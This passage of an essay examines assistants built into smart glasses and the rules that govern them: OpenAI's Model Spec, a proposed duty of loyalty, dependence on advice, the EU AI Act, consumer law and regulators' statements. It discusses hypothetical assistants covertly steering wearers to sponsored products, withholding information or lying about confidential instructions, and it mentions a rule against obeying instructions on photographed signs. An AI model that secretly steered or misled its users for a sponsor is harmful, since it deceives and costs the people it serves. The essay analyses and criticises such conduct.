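| Manipulation | Nobody may use the models for targeted or large-scale manipulation | Applies to every product |
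| Omission | The model doesn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | A default that the maker can override with an explicit instruction |
| Revenue | The model doesn't pursue income for OpenAI or other model providers | Applies, but doesn't cover the maker's own income |
| Openness | People can learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour | Encouraged, not required |

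OpenAI classes deliberate withholding as a form of lying, but a maker can override this rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its assistant not to mention other shops' products, and the assistant is right to comply. A glasses maker could likewise tell the assistant to mention only cafés that pay a commission.

Asking the assistant directly might not help. In another example, a developer wants to hide which model its product uses, and the correct reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". OpenAI warns that developers who mislead people may be breaking its usage policies and could face action against their accounts. But because the model will follow the developer's instruction, the wearer's protection depends on OpenAI finding out. The ban on manipulation still applies, though it is hard to enforce when advice is true but one-sided.

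OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. That may work when an assistant refuses to discuss sport, because users notice, but it won't work when an assistant doesn't mention a cheaper sandwich and the wearer never learns of it.

OpenAI accepts stricter limits on its own products than on other companies' products that use its models. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits never to use its system-level instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. It also says it intends to train its models to benefit users, not to raise revenue or keep people online needlessly. The same model could therefore give a wearer neutral advice in ChatGPT's phone app and slanted advice through another company's glasses. These rules don't bind a company that puts its own model in its glasses.

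The assistant should not follow instructions that appear in a photograph, such as those on a notice in a station hall. This rule helps against strangers who try to control the model through such text, but it doesn't cover false information. The model may still believe a sign that wrongly says a café has closed.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update to the rules, mainly concerning teenagers, false premises and being clear about what the model can do. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the rules fully. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released test scenarios for measuring how well the models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audits several developers' models against the developers' own rules, mostly using the same model as both subject and judge. This tests whether a model applies its rules consistently, but a model that misinterprets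 a rule may also judge its own violations of that rule as compliant.

### The case for a duty of loyalty

Any list of rules leaves gaps. A provider that can't take money for recommendations might sell influence over the questions the assistant asks, or over how it breaks ties. A general duty of loyalty would cover such tactics without naming them. Trustees and lawyers already have a legal duty of this kind. They must act in the interests of the people they serve, avoid conflicts of interest and take no secret profits. They have this duty because those people depend on them and can't easily check their work. A wearer also depends on the provider and can't easily check its work.

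The duty also reduces what the wearer would have to prove. A trustee who takes a secret commission has broken the duty even if the investment was good. Under the same standard, a wearer whose assistant sent them to a café for a commission wouldn't need to show that another café was better, which they usually couldn't do.

A common objection is that loyalty gives no clear answer when the wearer's own wishes conflict. Suppose the traveller is on the way to a wedding and asks the assistant to hold back any bad news until Sunday. On Saturday, a message arrives saying that the traveller's father is in hospital. Holding it back would follow the instruction, but the traveller would probably want to know, since the request was more likely about headlines and work than about family. But the assistant could be wrong about that, because someone waiting for a biopsy result might make the same request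 and mean it literally.

The rule on withholding makes this harder. If the assistant says on Saturday that it is withholding something, the traveller will know that something bad has happened. OpenAI recognised a similar problem with confidential instructions, since refusing to answer can reveal the secret. It lets the model reply as if it didn't know and, as a last resort, lie. That would be a poor solution here, because a wearer who learned of the lie would have reason to doubt every later answer.

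A better solution is to settle the details when the wearer makes the request. The assistant could ask whether to make exceptions for family emergencies and for anything that can't wait until Sunday. It could then say every evening, "I'm holding back bad news until Sunday, and you can ask for it at any time." Giving the same reminder even when there is no bad news would keep it from revealing whether there is any.

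This doesn't resolve every conflict. A court would struggle to say which choice was loyal in the biopsy case, but only because the wearer's own wishes conflict. The traveller may want both to know about the hospital and to have an untroubled weekend, but neither wish is a reason to send them to a café that pays the provider. A duty of loyalty can therefore strictly forbid the assistant from favouring the provider while allowing honest mistakes about the wearer's interests.

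### The Whispering Earring

Even a perfectly loyal adviser might harm the person it advises. Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012) describes a magical earring that has no aims of its own and advises its wearer to do whatever will make them happiest. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have chosen, and no one has ever regretted following it. At first it advises only on major decisions. Later it chooses breakfast and bedtime, and eventually it directs individual muscle movements. Its wearers live rich, successful lives, but after they die, the parts of their brains used for thought are found to have wasted away, while those that control reflexes have grown.

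The earring would pass most tests of loyalty. It serves the wearer's interests, has no sponsor and begins by warning every new wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." It gives that warning only once, and the people in the story's records ignored it.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Situating Vulnerability* about chatbots that speak in a caring, human manner. They argue that even when each reply is appropriate, the pattern the replies form over time can cause harm. Help meant to comfort people can deepen their dependence, and decisions can gradually pass from the person to the system. Rules that judge one message at a time would miss this. The paper's argument is ethical, and it does not measure how often this happens. Some evidence comes from satellite navigation, where research cited by Piumsomboon links heavy reliance to weaker spatial memory.

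Real assistants make mistakes, but this will keep their wearers thinking only if the mistakes are frequent enough to keep them alert. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100, its wearer gets little practice at judging, yet needs that judgement when the assistant misreads a medicine label.

Another reply is that people have always given up skills when tools made them unnecessary. Few regret no longer memorising telephone numbers, and a traveller might happily forget how to read a timetable. Deciding what to want, or whom to trust, seems different, because people use that ability to decide which tools to rely on. The disagreement is about whether judging for oneself has any value apart from its results. If not, the earring did its happy wearers no harm. Anyone who thinks they still lost something must believe that judgement is valuable in itself.

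Designers can also try to preserve the wearer's judgement. An assistant could ask for the wearer's guess before answering, or compare two options with reasons instead of naming the best. Piumsomboon proposes help that gradually fades, which suits a trainee electrician who wants to learn the job. It would be pointless for a traveller in a station they will never see again, and harmful to a deaf person who lost their captions. Help should therefore fade only for skills the wearer has chosen to keep. Some people would probably choose this, since several participants in Khan and colleagues' study wanted SpotMe to ask first so that they could keep thinking for themselves.

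A provider could measure dependence by randomly assigning new wearers to ordinary help or help that fades over time, then testing both groups without the device after six months. If the group with ordinary help had become worse at finding its way or comparing prices, wearers could decide whether the convenience was worth it.

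## What does the law already forbid, and what has been proposed?

A provider that takes secret payments for its recommendations probably breaks consumer law in the European Union and the United States. The EU also bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and most everyday steering falls short of that. Europe's newest texts on smart glasses mostly protect the people the glasses film.

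### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that nobody may sell or operate in the Union. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. To show that a system breaks the ban on manipulation, an authority must establish four things:

1. Technique: the system uses a subliminal technique, which works beyond a person's consciousness, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
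2. Distortion: the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
3. Impaired decision: it does this by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. Significant harm: the result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

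One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, mentions that virtual reality could make manipulation easier because it gives more control over the stimuli that reach a person. That reasoning fits a pass-through headset very well and clear lenses less well. The same recital covers techniques that people notice but can't resist, which might include the virtual logos in the Vision Pro study.

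The European Commission published draft guidance on the bans in February 2025, followed in July by its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, so courts may read the ban differently. They leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. They also connect the ban to an older European rule against subliminal advertising in audiovisual media, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. The older rule doesn't require significant harm, but it was made for broadcasters and video services, so an assistant's remarks in a supermarket probably fall outside it.

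### Glasses that lead to dearer groceries

Rosenberg describes glasses that guide a shopper towards more expensive products by making one aisle look slightly brighter. Even clear lenses could do this, since they can add light. Suppose a food company pays the provider for the effect, and a shopper who would have spent €60 a week spends €64.

The shopper can reasonably argue that the technique is subliminal or deceptive. It may count as subliminal if the light increases too gradually to notice, and as deceptive if the glasses appear to show the shop as it is. The provider would reply that shops have always put spotlights on expensive goods. The recital supports this reply, because it says that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with other laws. But shoppers know that shops use lighting to sell goods, while they assume that their own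 glasses work in their interest.

Distortion is easier to establish if the provider has tested the feature, since its own figures would show how much more people spent. The authority doesn't have to show that the provider meant to harm anyone, so a system that learned by itself to brighten the aisle could break the ban. However, the word "purposefully" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers accidental manipulation that isn't subliminal.

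The claim becomes weaker at the third element. The prices are still on the shelf, and the provider can argue that anyone who reads them makes an informed decision. It's also hard to show that the light changed a particular purchase. The book experiment gives an idea of the difficulty. If p₁ is the share of people who chose a sponsored book after persuasion, and p₀ is the share who did so with a neutral chatbot, then among those who chose one after persuasion, the share whose choice the persuasion changed is at least

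(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

| Chatbot | p₁ | p₀ | Minimum share of sponsored choices that persuasion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open persuasion | 61.2% | 26.8% | 56% |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 26.8% | 52% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 26.8% | 34% |

From these figures, a person who had used the openly persuasive chatbot could say that it had more likely than not changed their choice, but a person who had used the concealed one could not, although concealment is more dishonest. The comparison favors the provider because the neutral chatbot also put sponsored books first. Against the 20% expected with no promotion at all, the last figure rises to 51%. An authority has an easier task than an individual claimant because the Act also covers effects on groups.

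The case would most likely fail on significant harm. The shopper loses €208 a year, which is a nuisance for most people but serious for someone who struggles to pay the rent. Under the recital, harm can build up over time. But if a million wearers each lose €208, it's unclear whether an authority may treat the €208 million total as one significant harm under the Act or must ask whether any individual wearer was significantly harmed.

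A separate ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would apply to a provider that aimed the light at poor or confused shoppers, but it also requires significant harm. A claim under either ban would be much stronger if there were physical danger, for example if the glasses led a shopper with a nut allergy to a sponsored product and hid the allergy warning.

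### What providers must disclose

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act don't depend on harm. They apply regardless of a system's risk class, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's other requirements but left these duties largely unchanged.

| Duty | Applies from | Use to the wearer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious | 2 August 2026 | Slight, since wearers know they have an assistant |
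| Mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Mainly indirect, through an independent checker |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions | 2 August 2026 | Could reveal that the assistant monitors their reactions |
| Disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, sound or video | 2 August 2026 | Could expose a false price tag on a real product |

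The later date for marking comes from a four-month transition, described in COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the transition doesn't apply to the other duties. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

These duties require telling people that something is artificial, but not that somebody paid for it. An assistant that praises a sponsor's lemonade in a synthetic voice could comply fully without disclosing the sponsor. The deepfake rule covers content that resembles existing people, objects or places, so a provider might argue that it doesn't apply to Rosenberg's invented couple in the coffeehouse, who resemble nobody in particular.

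The duty on emotion recognition comes closest to addressing the feedback loop. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which could include inferring from a racing pulse that the wearer wants to buy something. A provider that measures only whether the wearer is paying attention might argue that it infers neither. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings stricter duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed those duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the list. The Act bans inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore can't use a courier's glasses to detect stress in their voice and choose the best moment to ask for overtime.

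### Misleading omissions in consumer law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive suits the grocery case better because it doesn't require significant harm. Under Article 7, a company misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and the omission is likely to lead them to buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. Hiding the information or giving it too late also counts, as does failing to make clear that a message is commercial when this isn't obvious from the context.

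This rule almost certainly covers failing to disclose that the sponsor paid for the brighter aisle. It's less likely to cover silence about cheaper products, because companies don't generally have to advertise their competitors' prices. An assistant that recommends the €2 lemonade probably doesn't break the rule by leaving out the €1 water, unless it promised to find the cheapest drink, in which case its silence makes the promise false.

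The Directive also lists practices that are always unfair. Since a 2019 amendment, these have included answering a consumer's online search with paid results without clearly disclosing that they are paid. Asking your glasses which sandwiches are vegetarian is very similar, but a court would have to decide whether a question about a physical shelf counts as an online search. If it doesn't, the general rule on omissions still applies.

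A spoken assistant has little time to make disclosures, and the Directive takes limits of time and space into account. That shouldn't excuse leaving out the word "sponsored", which takes less than a second to say. The bigger weakness of the disclosure law is that, judging by the book experiment, a provider could comply and still keep most of the extra sales.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is meant to update these rules. The Commission's 2025 consultation asked about manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalisation that takes advantage of people's weaknesses. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a formal proposal for the last quarter of that year. The Act isn't law, and after a proposal the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year. For wearers, the most useful addition would be a rule on evidence that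 required providers to show how their assistants chose a recommendation. The shopper then wouldn't have to prove that a light they never noticed had influenced them.

### Deception law in the United States

American federal law bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. An assistant that presents a paid recommendation as neutral advice would probably meet this test, even if the wearer lost only a few dollars.

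Complete silence is harder to fit into the test than a half-truth. If silence creates no false impression, the FTC has generally treated it as a possible unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC accepts that a small loss to many people can be a substantial injury. On that point, American law is clearer than the AI Act about the shoppers with the brighter aisle. But private citizens can't sue under the federal ban, so wearers depend on the FTC choosing to act or on their state's consumer law.

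Since 2019, California has banned bots that hide their artificial identity to sell people things. This does little to help a wearer who already knows that the assistant is artificial. Texas adopted a ban on AI manipulation in 2025, but it applies to systems that intentionally encourage self-harm, violence or crime and does not cover shopping.

A 2025 Utah law comes much closer to addressing the wearer's problem, although it applies only to mental health chatbots. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in conversation only if it identifies the advertisement and discloses the sponsorship. The company also may not select or tailor advertisements based on what a person tells the chatbot. Extending that second rule to assistants in glasses would bar companies from targeting advertisements based on the conversations the assistants translate.

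American rules that apply to smart glasses mostly govern recording. Ambrose (2026) points out in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that every state has a law on recording conversations. New York's courts don't let visitors wear smart glasses in courtrooms.

### What European regulators want from smart glasses

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its *Statement on Smart glasses* on 13 October 2026. The statement defines the glasses broadly enough to include those that only have speakers, but its five paragraphs on their specific risks are all about recording, surveillance or respect for other people's privacy. One sentence in its list of uses covers displays, noting that some glasses offer "augmented" experiences, but it doesn't discuss how such a display might affect the wearer.

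The statement's main practical point is that the GDPR's exemption for purely personal use covers wearers but not the companies that make the glasses or run the assistant, and that these companies can't pass their duties to the wearer. The Board's suggestions include bright lights, sounds and phone notifications that alert people nearby. The eight-page statement isn't binding on any company and names no manufacturer, according to *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026).

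The GDPR could still protect wearers, because their own gaze and pulse are personal data too. The EDPB stresses that any new use of data must be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected it. If glasses track a wearer's eyes to hold a label in place, using the same data to choose a sales pitch looks like a new purpose. A provider might get around this by asking for consent during set-up, when most people agree to everything. The GDPR also offers little protection when the assistant praises the same lemonade to everyone without using personal data.

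Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since asked for a common EU position on the glasses. They cited facial recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of gender violence, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, agreed that safeguards were necessary but expressed confidence in the existing rules. The five countries' reported concerns do not include what the glasses show or say to the wearer.

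Campaigners have mostly focused on the same subject. The European consumer organisation BEUC titled its letter on the glasses *Covert surveillance through “smart” glasses must not become the norm in Europe*. On 26 November, Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's AI glasses, and they expect a ruling by 24 December. They also want to stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands.

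A German lawsuit is more relevant to wearers. On 24 November, the country's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban, alleging that buyers weren't told that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. Soares reports that the federation also began proceedings against Meta over misleading advertising. The alleged omission concerns filming and happens at the point of sale, but the federation is using consumer law on behalf of the people who buy the glasses. It could bring a similar case over a hidden sponsor if someone found evidence of one. The Dutch authority's tests, which found that a pair of glasses had reported a nonexistent ambulance, show that regulators can look for such evidence.

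Because the attention is mostly on bystanders, a provider could satisfy every request in the Board's list of warnings and still sell places in its glasses' recommendations. The focus is understandable, since covert filming already hurts people, while nobody has shown that a provider secretly steers its wearers. Bystanders also never agreed to the glasses, unlike the wearers who bought them.

### Could anyone enforce Rosenberg's proposals?

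Taken literally, Rosenberg's proposed ban on feedback loops is too broad, because it would cover any chatbot that answers a shopper's objection, as well as Mirai, the prototype that persuades its wearer not to have a soda. The ban also depends on the idea of optimising persuasion, and almost any provider could say that its assistant was only meant to help.

A narrower, workable version would forbid anyone from using gaze, pulse, voice or expression to choose or adapt a message that a third party has paid for. It would still allow Mirai, because the wearer sets its goal. The Utah law shows that legislators can write such a rule.

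An inspector could test compliance by replaying the same shop scene to the assistant with different sensor readings. If the assistant pushed the sponsored product in 70% of replays with an excited pulse and 50% with a calm one, about 95 replays of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The provider would have to let the inspector feed in the readings, and the inspector would need to check that the test version was the one wearers use. The replays should vary the video too, because a hidden loop might go undetected if the ordinary scene description from the provider's cameras included the fact that the wearer "looks interested".

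Rosenberg's second proposal is to ban conversational agents that copy the user's own face, voice, gestures or way of speaking. Software that compares voices can easily detect a complete clone, but a slight resemblance is harder to detect. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in 1,000, and a provider gave the same standard voice to a million wearers, about 1,000 of them would appear to have an assistant that imitates them. Regulators would do better to forbid providers from using recordings of the wearer to shape the assistant's voice than to judge how similar the two voices sound.

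Either form of the ban would make Mirai's voice unlawful, because Rosenberg proposes no exception for people who agree. The word "appropriation" in the proposal might mean taking without permission, but a company should not have to rely on that reading to build a product. The ban would also fit oddly with the research on self-coaching. It would stop the cloned voice, which had no measurable effect on exercise in the small trial. But because a video clip isn't a conversational agent, it might allow the video of the wearer's face on a fitter body, which did have an effect.

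Rosenberg is more flexible about copying a person's rhythm or tone to build rapport. He accepts that this could help assistants and tutors, and asks for strict regulation rather than a ban. The same approach would suit cloned voices. A wearer could allow a clone of their own voice for one stated purpose, such as eating less sugar, and withdraw permission at any time. The provider would be barred from using that voice for anything a sponsor had paid for. This would allow coaching the wearer has agreed to and prevent the abuse that worries Rosenberg most. It wouldn't settle whether a person can freely agree to hear their own voice nagging them all day, but they could at least notice the nagging and switch it off.

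The third proposal, to mark promotional alterations, is the easiest to enforce because an inspector can check for the marks by putting on the glasses. Rosenberg suggests that a virtual product placed in the scene for a sponsor should glow or shimmer, and that virtual salespeople should look distinct from real ones and name their sponsor. European law already requires companies to make their commercial intent clear, so the proposal mainly adds a standard way to do so.

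However, the mark works badly for the supermarket aisle, since a shimmer around the brighter shelves would draw even more attention to the expensive products. A ban makes more sense than a mark for an alteration whose only purpose is to attract attention. A shimmer also can't mark an omission, because nothing in view has changed when a sponsor pays to have the cheaper water left out. Rosenberg separately wants strict regulation of "reality-masking", such as virtual fences that hide a homeless encampment. This is the part of the argument that comes closest to covering omission.

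Legislators could add a ban on paid feedback loops to Article 5 of the AI Act. They have already amended that article once, in 2026, to ban systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### The case against rules for one device

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that governments should use existing law against misuse of smart glasses and pass a general federal privacy law, instead of writing rules for the glasses. Ambrose, writing for the foundation, points out that smartphones and even early cameras caused similar alarm. A person can also film strangers with a phone, and laws on recording apply to both phones and glasses. Bans would also take the glasses away from blind people who use them to identify objects and avoid hazards.

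The argument is still compatible with some targeted measures. Ambrose suggests acting against accessories that cover the recording light without triggering the glasses' tamper detection, much as American law bans devices that jam police radar.

Much of this reasoning also applies to manipulation. Deception law doesn't depend on the device, and the strongest evidence of commercial steering comes from a chatbot on an ordinary screen. A rule against secret sponsorship that applied only to glasses would not cover the same assistant on the wearer's phone, and providers could move the sponsored advice there. Rules for one device also become outdated quickly when the market moves from speakers to displays within a few years.

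The comparison with phones doesn't hold for channels that replace what a user sees or hears, because a phone can't remove an exit sign from its owner's view or drop a sentence from a station announcement. Recording laws had been applied to hidden cameras for decades before smart glasses arrived, but no comparable body of law covers editing what a person sees. General consumer law could apply if an exit sign were hidden to sell something. It's less clear that it would apply if a badly designed filter hid the sign, and product safety law might fit that case better.

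Existing law also relies heavily on complaints. A woman who finds a video of herself online knows that somebody filmed her, even if she can't tell who. But the shopper in the brighter aisle pays slightly more for groceries without knowing there is anything to complain about. Ambrose's argument is fairly persuasive about what the law should forbid, since paid deception is already illegal on any device, but it doesn't show how anyone would discover the deception. To do that, a regulator would need the provider's payment records and a reliable record of what the glasses showed.
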